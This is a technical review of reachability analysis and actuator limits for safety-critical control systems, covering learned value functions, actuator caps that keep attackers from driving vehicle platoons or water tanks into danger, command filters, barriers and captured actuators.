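The ship is 45 metres long, sails at 5 metres per second and is initially turning at 5 degrees per second. Its rudder range falls from ±25 to ±20 degrees, so ε is 5 degrees. They plot the resulting sets after 0.5, 1 and 3 seconds. Working through their formulas with angles in radians gives these approximate ranges at 3 seconds, measured from the path with the rudder centred:

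| Quantity | Full rudder | Reduced rudder | Guaranteed by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading (degrees) | ±0.66 | ±0.53 | ±0.51 |
| Turning rate (degrees per second) | ±0.43 | ±0.34 | ±0.32 |

The guaranteed range of turning rates covers about 99 percent of the true range at half a second and 95 percent at three seconds. The results are less precise when the dynamics change too. With the ship's speed raised to 7 metres per second, the outer approximation includes a large area of unreachable states, because it has to cover a shift in the set as well as a change in its size.

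The ship example works well partly because little drift can build up in three seconds. The bound can be much looser over longer times, as in the system x′ = −x + u, starting at zero, when the cap on |u| is reduced from 1 to 0.9. The true gap between the reachable sets under the two caps never exceeds 0.1, because the −x term pulls the paths together. The method ignores that effect because it bounds the absolute rate of change, so its bound on the gap grows as 0.1(eᵗ − 1). The guaranteed set covers 81 percent of the true reachable set under the reduced cap at t = 1 and 29 percent at t = 2, and it is empty by t = 3.

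Using a separate bound for each variable can also give stronger guarantees. In a five-variable system of linked parts, El-Kebir and colleagues lowered the command limits from ±2 to ±1.9. A single bound for all the variables guaranteed nothing for two of them, whereas separate bounds preserved 67 and 72 percent of their ranges.

When each variable in a system depends only on itself and earlier ones, the computation needed for the adjustment grows linearly with dimension, so a vehicle's own computer could run it. Computing the original reachable set is harder. El-Kebir and colleagues kept their examples to two and five variables mainly because accurate original sets for larger systems required too much computation.

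### The value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from D and deals with nonlinear dynamics directly. It begins with a margin h(s) that is positive outside D and zero or negative inside. For a tank, h can be the room left before it overflows. The *value function* V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state s if the controller does its best to keep the margin large. In discrete time it satisfies

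V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

where f(s,a) is the next state after command a. The viable set consists of the states with V(s) > 0. Where V(s) ≤ 0, failure is unavoidable.

Suppose a tank overflows at level 5 and its inflow is 0, 1 or 2 units per step. In each step the current inflow enters the tank, and then the operator can change the inflow by at most 1. The computation starts with V = h = 5 − level in every cell and applies the formula repeatedly until nothing changes:

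| Inflow | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

At level 2 with inflow 2, V starts at 3. After one step the level is 4 whatever the operator does, so the first pass lowers V to 1. The best command cuts the inflow to 1 during that step, but the tank still reaches level 5 after the second step. The second pass therefore lowers V to 0, which means the state is safe for one step but not for two.

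Removing commands leaves fewer options to maximize over, so it can lower V but never raise it. If the valve jams and the inflow cannot fall, every state with a positive inflow eventually overflows. Replacing the maximum with a minimum identifies the states from which failure is possible. To include disturbances, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, take the maximum over commands of the minimum over disturbances.

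In continuous time the formula becomes a partial differential equation, which programs usually solve on a grid. Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, solved it for a simulated car with four state variables, using a grid of 50 × 50 × 50 × 30 points (3.75 million). They then required a short-horizon planner to end each plan in a state with V ≥ 0. When it planned 10 steps ahead, all its runs succeeded, compared with 80 percent without the value function.

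The number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension. At 50 points per variable, six variables need 15.6 billion points and twelve need about 2.4 × 10²⁰. Grids are therefore practical for about four or five variables, or for larger systems that split into small independent parts. A finer grid brings the computed value closer to the true V, but the result can still be too high or too low.

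Polynomial methods can avoid the grid and still give a proof. Xue, Fränzle and Zhan (2018), in *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties*, study systems with polynomial dynamics and uncertain inputs but no controls. They look for states from which the system is certain to end in a target region without breaking any constraint before then. Their method finds a polynomial p such that every state with p ≤ 0 has this property. It requires solving only one semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrix inequalities that designers also use to choose caps. The states it finds form an inner approximation of the true set, which under suitable assumptions converges to that set as the degree of p rises. High-dimensional systems are still hard to compute, since a general polynomial of degree 6 has 210 coefficients in 4 variables but 18,564 in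 12.

### Learned value functions

A neural network can store V without a grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network on randomly chosen states and times. Training reduces the *residual*, the amount by which the network's output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so it doesn't require correct values of V as training data. Training starts near the final time, where V equals the known margin, and works backwards.

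*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the computation this approach requires depends mainly on how complicated V is, not on the number of state variables. But V is often complicated in large systems. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach uses data inefficiently and performs poorly on high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics and constraints.

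Wang and colleagues used a learned value function, V, for a simulated robot arm with 12 state variables, far too many for a grid. The arm had to carry a cup of coffee around an obstacle without spilling. It succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, compared with 3 of 15 without the value function. The researchers acknowledge that the learned V gives no formal guarantee.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on systems with up to 80 variables. It divides the time horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. To find the best command, it tries the upper and lower limit of each actuator and keeps whichever leads to the better value. At 80 variables, it wrongly predicted success for about 2 percent of the states that fail. The 80-variable system splits into small parts, so they could calculate the correct answer for comparison, but this also makes the result weak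 evidence for systems where all 80 variables affect one another. Their hardest test with coupled variables was a 13-variable quadrotor flying through a gate.

They also trained a racing-car value function whose input included an overhead image of 128 × 128 pixels. In 50 simulated trials on unfamiliar tracks, the car never crashed when the value function could override its controller, compared with a 48 percent crash rate without the override. A physical model car completed ten laps without a collision.

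A learned V can be too high or too low, and where it is too high, it can label an unsafe state safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach's training penalizes both kinds of error equally. They compared DeepReach's V with the true V in a pursuit between two aircraft. In a six-variable version of the problem, DeepReach's V was on the safe side, at or below the true value, at only 47 percent of states.

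In their alternative, the network's form guarantees that V never exceeds the current margin. Training pushes the residual to at least ε below zero, which tends to make V lower than its true value. A further penalty keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe. With these changes, V was at or below the true value at 99 percent of states in the six-variable problem.

Givens and colleagues then used each learned V as a safety filter, which overrides an ordinary controller whenever V ≤ 0. In the three-variable version of the pursuit, the collision rate from safe states was 17.8 percent without a filter, 4.6 percent with DeepReach and zero with their method. When they removed the penalty and ε, the network classified every state as unsafe and the collision rate rose to 34.8 percent. The filter was then always in control, but V probably gave it no useful information about where to steer.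 A V that marks too many states as unsafe can therefore cause harm when it is also used to choose the commands.

### Statistical checks

The theory behind ConDR guarantees that the set where V ≤ δT contains every truly unsafe state, but only if the residual is at most δ at every state and time and V never exceeds the current margin. Nobody can test every state, so Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random samples. Their estimate holds for 99 percent of the sampled distribution, with 99.9 percent confidence. For a 13-variable quadrotor, the enlarged unsafe set filled 7.1 percent of the state space with their method and 12.4 percent with DeepReach.

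Feng and colleagues tested the safe set by simulating 100,000 flights. For their quadrotor, they certified 3.65 percent of the state space as having a failure rate of at most 1 percent, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. This was almost all of the 3.73 percent that the network had classified as safe. The region is small partly because gravity makes most random starting states break the limit on vertical speed. Neither of the two competing methods produced a region that passed this test. Givens and colleagues call an unsafe state labelled safe a "false negative", while Feng and colleagues call it a "false positive".

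A 1 percent failure rate may be acceptable for a model car but is far too high for an actuator that could kill bystanders. If tests are sampled independently and none fails, about 690 are enough to show with 99.9 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million tests.

Testing more samples does not protect against an adversary, because the guarantee applies only to states drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker can search for the rare states where V is wrong. For a controller that may be hostile, a proven outer approximation is much stronger evidence than a learned V with a very low measured failure rate.

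### Partly known dynamics

All these methods need a model, which damage or poor data can make unreliable. *Reachability of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Shafa and Ornik, 2021) considers a system x′ = f(x) + G(x)u after an accident. It assumes that brief test commands have revealed the values of f and G at the current state, taken as x = 0, and that there are known limits L_f and L_G on how fast f and G can change with the state.

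Many different systems fit this information. A velocity is guaranteed if every one of them can produce it. Let σ be the smallest nonzero singular value of G(0), which measures the actuators' strength in their weakest direction. When the actuators can push in every direction, the guaranteed velocities at distance r from the start include a ball centred on f(0) with radius

σ − (L_f + L_G)r

The ball shrinks with distance because the measurements become less informative. A system that uses only the velocities in the ball is fully known, so standard methods can compute its reachable set, which is an inner approximation of the real system's reachable set.

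Shafa and Ornik consider a quadrotor that is spinning at 15 radians per second in roll and 10 in pitch after a collision. In their model, σ is 111.1, and they set both L_f and L_G to 1. They show that the quadrotor can stop both rotations within a quarter of a second, whatever its exact dynamics.

Proving that a state is unreachable requires the opposite calculation, which includes every velocity that any system consistent with the available information could produce. For the quadrotor, all changes of up to 18.8 radians per second are certainly reachable after a quarter of a second, and none above 41.1 are. After a full second, these limits are 41 and 405. Uncertainty about the dynamics therefore weakens a safety proof very quickly, even when it leaves a useful estimate of what the system can do. Both limits also depend on L_f and L_G, which come from knowledge of the design and may be wrong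 after severe damage.

A learned V can allow for some model error. Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual is at least ε below zero everywhere, V remains conservative as long as the model error changes the relevant term of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by no more than ε. They tested this by making the pursuing aircraft faster, and the other aircraft slower, than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed roughly level until the proportional speed error reached about ε, and then rose. A larger ε tolerated a larger error but made the learned unsafe set less accurate.

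## Choosing limits that keep dangerous states out of reach

In the two-tank example, x₂ stays below 3 as long as the caps on the two pumps add up to 1.5 or less. Many pairs of caps meet that condition. Setting both to zero does too, but then the tanks can't be used. The design problem is to find the loosest caps for which the reachable set does not overlap the dangerous set D.

The caps also have to work no matter who issues the commands. An intruder can falsify a sensor reading, so that an uncompromised controller sends the wrong command, or replace the command itself. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) point out that both attacks have to pass through an actuator, and they apply the limit there.

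### From an ellipsoid to a set of caps

Kafash and colleagues use the linear model x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with m actuators and a separate cap |u_j| ≤ r_j on each. The dangerous set D has one or more flat boundaries, called hyperplanes, each defined by a pair of c and b. A state is dangerous if c′x ≥ b for any of these pairs. The method encloses the reachable set in an ellipsoid, then adjusts the caps until the ellipsoid is on the safe side of every hyperplane.

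To build the ellipsoid, they give each state a score V(x) = x′Px, where the matrix P makes the score positive everywhere except at zero. The states with V(x) ≤ m form an ellipsoid centred on zero. They then look for a P, and a number a between 0 and 1, such that every state and command satisfies

V(x(k+1)) ≤ aV(x(k)) + (1 − a) Σ_j u_j(k)²/r_j²

Each term in the sum is at most 1, so the sum is at most m. If V(x(k)) is at most m, then V(x(k+1)) is at most am + (1 − a)m = m. A system that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore never leaves it.

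Both sides of this condition are quadratic in x and u, so it reduces to a matrix inequality. Let Y be the inverse of P, and let Γ be the diagonal matrix of squared caps r_j². The condition is equivalent to

Y ⪰ AYA′/a + BΓB′/(1 − a)

where A′ is the transpose of A, and ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues. The first term on the right comes from the dynamics acting on the ellipsoid, and the second comes from the commands. Looser caps make the second term larger and so require a larger ellipsoid.

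The largest value of c′x inside the ellipsoid is √(m c′Yc), so the ellipsoid stays on the safe side of the hyperplane c′x = b if c′Yc ≤ b²/m, a constraint that is linear in Y.

The last step is to choose Y and the new caps together. Kafash and colleagues minimize the sum of 1/r_j², with no new cap above its actuator's physical limit. For a fixed a, this is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. They solve it for many values of a.

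For the two tanks, with D as x₂ ≥ 3 and a chosen to minimize the sum, the procedure gives caps of about 0.61 on the harmless pump and 0.66 on the hazardous one. These caps are safe, but they add up to only 1.28 when a total of 1.5 would also be safe, and they restrict the harmless pump more than the hazardous one.

### What the ellipsoid costs

Kafash and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system with two states and two inputs, whose squares are physically limited to 8 and 10. With one dangerous region, 0.1x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, the method lowers these limits to 7.54 and 5.14. Adding a second region, 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2√5 (about 4.47), lowers them further to 1.77 and 0.76.

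They also designed a single squared cap of 5.9 for both inputs, which keeps the system out of the first region, and tested it with 10,000 simulated trajectories of 1,000 steps each. They judged that the ellipsoid fitted the simulated states closely. The simulations test only this fit, since the matrix inequality already proves that no trajectory leaves the ellipsoid.

The formula for h(c), the furthest the system can reach in direction c, measures the ellipsoid's fit more exactly. With squared caps of 7.54 and 5.14, the system can reach at most 2.63 toward the first hyperplane, which is at 3. The ellipsoid touches that hyperplane, so it overstates the reach in that direction by about 14 percent.

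Kafash and colleagues turn to ellipsoids because computing the exact reachable set is intractable. That is true of its full shape, but when D has flat boundaries the designer needs only h(c) for each boundary. With independent caps, h(c) is a weighted sum of the caps, so h(c) ≤ b is an ordinary linear constraint on them. Using these constraints with the same objective gives looser caps:

| Design | Squared cap, input 1 | Squared cap, input 2 | Furthest reach toward the limiting hyperplane |
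|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | 8 | 10 | 3.25 (limit 3) |
| One region, ellipsoid | 7.54 | 5.14 | 2.63 (limit 3) |
| One region, exact reach | 8 | 7.74 | 3 (limit 3) |
| Two regions, ellipsoid | 1.77 | 0.76 | 3.89 (limit 4.47) |
| Two regions, exact reach | 2.04 | 1.08 | 4.47 (limit 4.47) |

For the first region, the exact constraint leaves the cap on input 1 unchanged and lowers the cap on input 2 by 12 percent, compared with 28 percent for the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's advantage is that its guarantee covers every starting state inside it, while the exact caps in the table assume that the system starts at zero.

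### What "loosest" means

Kafash and colleagues choose the caps r_j by minimizing the sum of 1/r_j², which heavily penalizes any very small cap and therefore favours balanced ones. This differs from their stated goal of making the bounding ellipsoid as large as possible so that the system loses as little of its reachable set as it can.

The two-tank example shows the difference even without the ellipsoid. Among pairs of caps that add up to 1.5, the trace is smallest when both are 0.75, which gives a reachable set with an area of 15. Capping the harmless pump at 1 and the hazardous one at 0.5 is equally safe, but gives a reachable set with an area of 18.7.

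Area is not obviously the right goal either, since only some reachable states are useful. The same group's *Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits* (2018) designs caps that keep the dangerous states out of reach while leaving a list of operating states reachable. Proving that the operating states stay reachable requires an inner approximation.

### Platoons under attack

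Kafash and colleagues' main case study is a platoon of three vehicles travelling one metre apart at 60 km/h. Each vehicle has an onboard controller that uses radar or lidar to keep its distance. A second controller adds acceleration commands based on data the vehicles share by radio, and the attacker can falsify those commands. D contains every state in which the gap between two neighbouring vehicles is zero or less.

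| Vehicle | Original squared cap | Designed squared cap | Original cap (m/s²) | Designed cap (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rear) | 1.2 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| 2 (middle) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 3 (leader) | 1.1 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.17 |

In the simulation, the attacker takes over the radio commands after 25 seconds and forces the vehicles to speed up and slow down. The two rear vehicles crash under the original caps, but none crash under the designed caps, which are 75 to 84 percent lower. The platoon takes longer to settle at its target speed with the designed caps. Without friction, a vehicle would take 16 seconds to change its speed by 10 km/h at a command of 0.17 m/s², compared with 2.5 seconds at 1.1 m/s².

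The caps apply only to the second controller's commands, so the onboard controller can still brake harder. But the proof relies on the onboard controller's behaviour, which is part of the matrix A. An attacker who blinded the radar would change A, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The proof also requires A to be stable. Kafash and colleagues note that if the system is unstable without control, the reachable set is unbounded however small the caps are. Before designers can protect such a system with caps, they need a stabilizing controller that the attacker cannot tamper with.

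*DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) shows why a designer should not simply lower the caps until known attacks fail. It simulates four vehicles two metres apart, with an attacker who controls the first and last and wants the middle two to collide. With caps of 4 m/s², the attacker can make them crash within two seconds by braking the first vehicle and accelerating the last. With caps of 2.3 m/s², the same attack fails however long it lasts.

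But an optimization program found another attack that works at a cap of 2.3 m/s². The rear vehicle accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, which sends a growing wave through the platoon and causes a crash after 8 seconds. The attack alternates because, by the formula for h(c), the worst command reverses direction whenever c′Aⁱb_j changes sign. The ellipsoid method gave a cap of 1.58 m/s², which is proven safe against every possible sequence of commands on the two attacked channels. The loosest safe cap is between 1.58 and 2.3 m/s².

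Safety also depends on how many channels an attacker controls. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) modified a popular testbed for control-system security, which had been vulnerable through a single actuator, and proved the new version safe against any attack on one actuator. The proof does not cover attacks on two actuators.

### When the model is wrong

The ellipsoid makes caps stricter than necessary, but errors in the linear model can make them too loose. Giraldo and colleagues' other case study has both problems. Its system has four water tanks, each 20 cm high, and two pumps that run on 0 to 12 volts. The two lower tanks normally hold 12 cm of water, and D contains every state in which a tank overflows.

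Of four attacks tried with the original pumps, random commands and a falsified sensor reading did little, but a constant change to the pump commands overflowed one tank, and an optimized attack overflowed both lower tanks. The ellipsoid method then limited the first pump to within 1.48 volts of its normal setting and the second to within 1.65 volts. A search for attacks lasting up to 5,000 steps found none that worked.

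In the linear model, running both pumps at their new maximum raises the water in the first tank to 18.95 cm, about a centimetre below the rim. But water drains through a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, so the outflow grows more slowly than the linear model assumes. Solving the square-root equation with Giraldo and colleagues' parameters gives a final level of 19.94 cm, less than a millimetre below the rim.

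The ellipsoid was therefore stricter than the linear model required, and this happened to cover the model's error. If the designers had used exact reach in the linear model and let the level rise to 20 cm, the real tank would have risen to about 21.3 cm and overflowed. A designer who replaces the ellipsoid with an exact calculation should add a margin for model error.

Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is reliable only near its operating point, and suggest switching between several models. Lin, Chong and Murguia (2025), in *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities [Extended Version]*, instead include nonlinear terms in the proof if they are sector bounded, meaning that each term's graph lies between two straight lines through the origin. They use invariant sets, which a system cannot leave once inside, to give conditions under which a system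 with these terms stays safe during attacks on its sensors and actuators.

Another assumption concerns the starting state. Giraldo and colleagues say that the design problem always has a solution if the system starts in a safe state, because caps of zero would keep it safe. This is true at equilibrium but can fail from other safe states, as with the chemical tank that held 37 cubic metres at full inflow. In the platoon, a gap that is already closing when the attack begins may likewise put the system outside the ellipsoid.

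### Caps that tighten near danger

Giraldo and colleagues warn that fixed caps can make a system sluggish, and suggest leaving the actuators unrestricted when the state is far from D and restricting them as it gets closer. Bohon (2020), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Actuation Limits on Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this idea on a simulated ship's autopilot. Very tight limits scored badly on both performance and resistance to attack because they prevented manoeuvres the ship needed. Limits that applied only in high-risk states had the best overall scores. The scores come from a fixed set of attacks, so they are weaker evidence than a proof.

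A cap that depends on the state is a gate, and it works only if the state is measured correctly. An attacker who falsifies the sensors could make a dangerous state look safe and keep the caps loose. Fixed caps avoid this problem because they need no measurements.

How engineers enforce a cap also matters. Giraldo and colleagues give the example of replacing a valve that can pass 470 litres per second with one that can pass only 330. An intruder on the network cannot undo that change. They also allow for software caps, but warn that adjustable ones may become another target.

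### Filtering commands

A fixed cap limits all commands of the same size equally, even though some are much more dangerous than others. In the two-tank example, running the hazardous pump steadily at 1 unit per step pushes x₂ toward 2, while alternating between +1 and −1 moves it only about 0.67 in each direction. A cap low enough to make the steady command safe also weakens alternating commands, which may be useful corrections.

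Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, replace the cap with a filter between the controller and the actuators. The filter has an internal state x_f, which lets its output depend on past commands as well as the current one:

x_f′ = A_f x_f + B_f u_c
u_f = C_f x_f + D_f u_c

Here u_c is the command from the controller and u_f is the command that reaches the actuators. The designer chooses the four matrices so that an ellipsoid containing all the plant's reachable states lies inside a safe set. The attacker can choose any u_c within known limits but cannot alter the filter.

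A filter that blocked everything would also be safe, so the designer limits how much it may distort the commands. The H-infinity norm measures this as the largest possible ratio of the root-mean-square size of the distortion, u_f − u_c, to that of the original command. After some changes of variable and with a few parameters fixed in advance, the problem is again a semidefinite program.

Their example has two actuators, each with an internal state that must stay below about 8. Without a filter, the ellipsoid extends beyond the safe set, and they conclude that attacks are feasible. This doesn't follow, because the ellipsoid is an outer approximation and can include states that no attack can reach. With the parameters they give, commands of size 2 or less can push an actuator's state no further than 1.33, so the plant was already safe without the filter.

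Their filter also behaves much like a fixed reduction. It multiplies each command by roughly 0.46 at any frequency, so it weakens even small corrections, which a cap would leave unchanged. Filters can be less restrictive than caps in principle, but this example does not show it. Escudero and colleagues call their method conservative, partly because it considers only ellipsoids of a particular form.

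*Safety-Preserving Filters Against Stealthy Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to systems with a controller and a fault detector. Its filter can defend against stealthy attacks, which avoid setting off the detector, or against attackers who ignore it. The proof assumes limits on the size of the false signals the attacker can add. These limits depend on the attacker's resources and are not enforced by the design, so the guarantee is weaker than one based on the actuators' own limits. *Safety Filters Against Actuator Attacks* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) applies filters to a simulated aircraft's stability system.

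### Changing what an actuator does

Instead of limiting the commands, designers can change the matrix B, which determines how each command affects the state. In the chemical plant, a cap on the vent limits the relief to the tank as much as it limits the release outside. Connecting the vent to a closed vessel would still relieve the tank but release nothing outside, at least until the vessel is full.

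*Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (2025) applies similar reasoning to vehicles, treating both the location and size of the actuators as design choices. Das and Ornik (2026) give a more general method in *Input Matrix Optimization for Desired Reachable Set Warping of Linear Systems*. They search a set of possible matrices B for the one that extends the reachable set farthest in a chosen direction d.

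The problem is easiest when A has real eigenvalues and d is an eigenvector of A′ with eigenvalue μ. The quantity d′x then changes at the rate

μ d′x + d′Bu

so no other combination of states affects it. The command that pushes it furthest is always the one with the largest d′Bu. If the permitted commands form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and N corners, that command is at a corner. The designer can therefore find the best B for each corner separately and keep the best of the N results.

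Improving safety usually means shrinking the reachable set, which Das and Ornik do by replacing the maximum over B with a minimum. This minimum must account for the attacker, who will choose the u that makes d′Bu large. A matrix that gives a very low value at one corner may give a very high one at the opposite corner. The designer can avoid this by finding the B with the smallest t such that d′Bu ≤ t at every corner, which is a convex problem if the set of possible matrices is convex.

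Das and Ornik's main example is a linear model of a fighter jet with four control surfaces, each of which can move by up to 0.1 radians. Yaw also affects roll in their matrix A, so the roll direction is not an eigenvector of A′. Their theorem therefore does not cover this direction, although they present it as covered, and does not prove that their design is the best one.

In this example, the small changes to B that Das and Ornik allow can reduce the maximum roll acceleration from the control surfaces by only about 9 percent. Tightening every surface's limit from 0.1 to 0.091 radians would have the same effect on roll but would also weaken pitch and yaw.

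## When the restricted actuator is needed for recovery, or is captured

Caps and filters keep an attacker from pushing a system into danger, but they also limit an operator who is trying to get it out. In the two-tank example this did no harm, because excess gas leaks away on its own. Other systems drift toward failure unless an actuator counteracts the drift, and restricting that actuator can make some catastrophes unavoidable even if it prevents others.

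### A system that needs its actuators

Take a single quantity x, such as the tilt of a balancing machine, that doubles in every step unless the actuators oppose it:

x becomes 2x + u_s + u_h

As before, u_s is harmless, u_h belongs to the hazard class, and each can take any value from −1 to 1. The system fails if x grows without limit in either direction.

With both actuators working, the controller can cancel up to 2 units per step. At x = 2 that is just enough to hold x steady, since 2 × 2 − 2 = 2. From x = 2.1, even full correction lets x rise to 2.2, then 2.4, then 2.8, and it keeps growing. The viable set, the states from which some admissible control avoids failure, is therefore |x| ≤ 2. Removing u_h halves the available correction and shrinks the viable set to |x| ≤ 1, so a machine at x = 1.5 can no longer be recovered.

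Removing u_h also does little to stop sabotage. Starting from zero, a hostile controller can push x to 2, 6, 14 and 30 in four steps with both actuators, and to 1, 3, 7 and 15 with u_s alone, a delay of about one step. Starting a runaway takes only a small push, much less than stopping one.

The room for recovery depends on the actuators' strength relative to the drift. If x grew by a factor a > 1 per step and the actuators could together supply r, the viable set would be |x| ≤ r/(a − 1). *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives a continuous-time version with several variables, each with its own drift rate η and control strength ζ. An elliptical safe region can extend no further than ζ/η along each axis. In the paper's example, this limit is 2.5 along the axis with weak drift (0.4) and a strong actuator (1), but only 0.43 along the axis with strong drift (1.4) and a weaker actuator (0.6). Halving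 the second actuator's strength would halve the limit on its axis and leave the other unchanged.

Restricting an actuator shrinks the viable set without changing the dangerous set, so an alarm tuned for the unrestricted plant may sound too late.

A real controller may also recover from fewer states than the viable set contains. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), researchers simulated worn thrusters by weakening three of a quadrotor's four thrusters by 10 to 20 percent and strengthening the fourth by 10 percent. A learned controller could still recover from considerable pushes, but over a much smaller range than before. A controller that relied on a model of the healthy craft failed almost every test. The researchers expect the model-based controller to do much better if it can estimate the failure, so a designer who restricts an actuator should also update the controller that uses it.

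### The barrier

De Doná and Lévine study the edge of the viable set, which they call the *admissible set*, for nonlinear systems over an unlimited horizon. Part of the edge lies on the limit of the permitted region, at states where some command can still keep the system from crossing that limit. The rest, which they call the *barrier*, lies inside the permitted region.

Esterhuizen and Lévine (2015) explain in *Barriers in nonlinear control systems with mixed constraints* that a system that leaves the admissible set across the barrier will inevitably break a limit, and cannot return to the set before it does. In the chemical tank with its vent locked, stopping an inflow of q adds q² cubic metres, so the barrier is the curve x₁ + q² = 40.

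To find a barrier, De Doná and Lévine start where it meets the limit and work backwards. The path there just touches the limit without crossing it. At each point along the path, a vector λ points outward across the barrier and satisfies two conditions:

dλ/dt = −J′λ
min over u of λ′f(x,u) = 0

Here J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to x, and a prime marks a transpose. The second condition means that even the best command can only move the system along the barrier, not back across it.

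Their first example is a weight on a spring with friction. If y is its position and v its velocity, then

dy/dt = v
dv/dt = u − 2y − 2v

The force u is at most 1 in either direction, and y must not exceed 1. The barrier meets this limit at v = 0, and along it the force pulls back at full strength. Solving the equations backwards from there shows that the weight can pass y = 0 at a speed of up to 3.59 and still stop in time. Halving the maximum force reduces this speed to 3.36, and removing the force reduces it to 3.10. The spring and the friction provide most of the deceleration, so removing the actuator reduces the safe speed by only 14 percent, whereas removing one of two equal actuators in the doubling example halved the viable set.

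De Doná and Lévine found that the admissible set is considerably smaller when the spring hardens as it stretches. Such a spring stores more energy, so a weight released from far on the other side can overshoot the limit.

A restriction can also trap a system without making it fail, as another of their examples shows:

dx₁/dt = 1 − x₂²
dx₂/dt = u

The command u again lies between −1 and 1, and x₁ must stay between −1 and 3. The system can rest at x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1, since x₁ stops moving at both. To switch from one to the other, x₂ has to pass through zero, and x₁ moves to the right as it does. If the command is capped at r, x₁ moves at least 4/(3r). The permitted range is 4 units wide, so switching becomes impossible once the cap falls below one third. Both resting points are still viable, so an analyst who checked only whether they were safe would miss that the operator can no longer switch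 between them.

Esterhuizen and Lévine extend the method to constraints that involve both the state and the command, as a gate does. Their proof requires the constraints to vary smoothly, so it covers a cap that tightens gradually but not a lock that opens abruptly at a threshold.

### When an actuator stops obeying

A *captured actuator* still works at full strength but is controlled by a fault or an adversary. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) gives the example of the Nauka module, which docked with the International Space Station in 2021. A software failure fired Nauka's thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel, so its limited fuel supply acted as a total cap and ended the incident.

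Standard fault-handling methods don't deal well with a captured actuator, which can push as hard as it did when healthy and change direction at any moment. Fault-tolerant control usually deals with actuators that have jammed or weakened. Robust control is designed for disturbances much smaller than the controls, and adaptive control needs time to estimate what has changed.

In the doubling example, let an adversary capture u_h and call its command w. Suppose the controller can measure w in time to respond within the same step. At any positive x, the adversary chooses w = 1, the controller can do no better than u_s = −1, and x doubles. Only x = 0 is viable, because there the controller can cancel every push exactly. If the controller has to choose u_s before it sees w, x = 0 is not viable either, because the adversary can always move x at least 1 unit away from zero and then keep it moving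 farther away.

Bouvier and Ornik analyze the general linear system

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw

where u contains the commands that still obey and w contains the captured ones. They call a target *resiliently reachable* if, whatever w does, the controller can bring the system there in finite time using only what w has done so far. The system is *resiliently stabilizable* if it can return to zero from every start, and *resilient* if it can reach every target from every start.

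Write BU for all the pushes that the obedient actuators can produce. The control left over after cancelling the worst that the captured actuators can do is

Z = { z in BU : z − Cw is in BU for every possible w }

If z belongs to Z, the controller can respond to any w with a command that satisfies Bu = z − Cw, so the net push is z. When all the actuators push along one line, the size of Z is the strength of the actuators the controller still commands minus the strength of the captured ones. In the doubling example, the size is 1 − 1 = 0.

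Z always lies inside BU, the set that remains when the captured actuators are switched off. Switching off a captured actuator is therefore never worse for control than counteracting it. With n equally strong actuators along one line, the total strength is n when all are under control, n − 1 after removing one, and n − 2 after an adversary captures one, so capturing one actuator reduces strength as much as removing two.

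### Hájek's duality theorem

A captured actuator turns control into a game against an opponent, which is usually very hard to solve. Hájek's duality theorem, from 1974, replaces the game with an ordinary reachability problem. It considers the system

dx/dt = Ax + z, with z in Z

The captured system can reach zero at time T, whatever w does, exactly when this ordinary system can reach zero at time T. If the ordinary system can get there by following a plan z, the controller can read w and choose its own input so that the two together produce z. The converse, that no strategy can do better, relies on the dynamics being linear.

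Bouvier and Ornik extended the theorem from a target of zero to any target. An analyst can therefore study a captured system with the zonotope methods used for ordinary systems by replacing the usual commands with Z. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators*, proved the simple direction for a broad class of nonlinear systems and left the other open. *Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) studies captured actuators in nonlinear systems whose state must stay within a bounded region.

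If the obedient actuators have strength to spare in every direction, so that Z contains a small ball around zero, the eigenvalues of A settle the matter:

- The system is resiliently stabilizable exactly when no eigenvalue has a positive real part.
- It is resilient exactly when every eigenvalue has a real part of zero.

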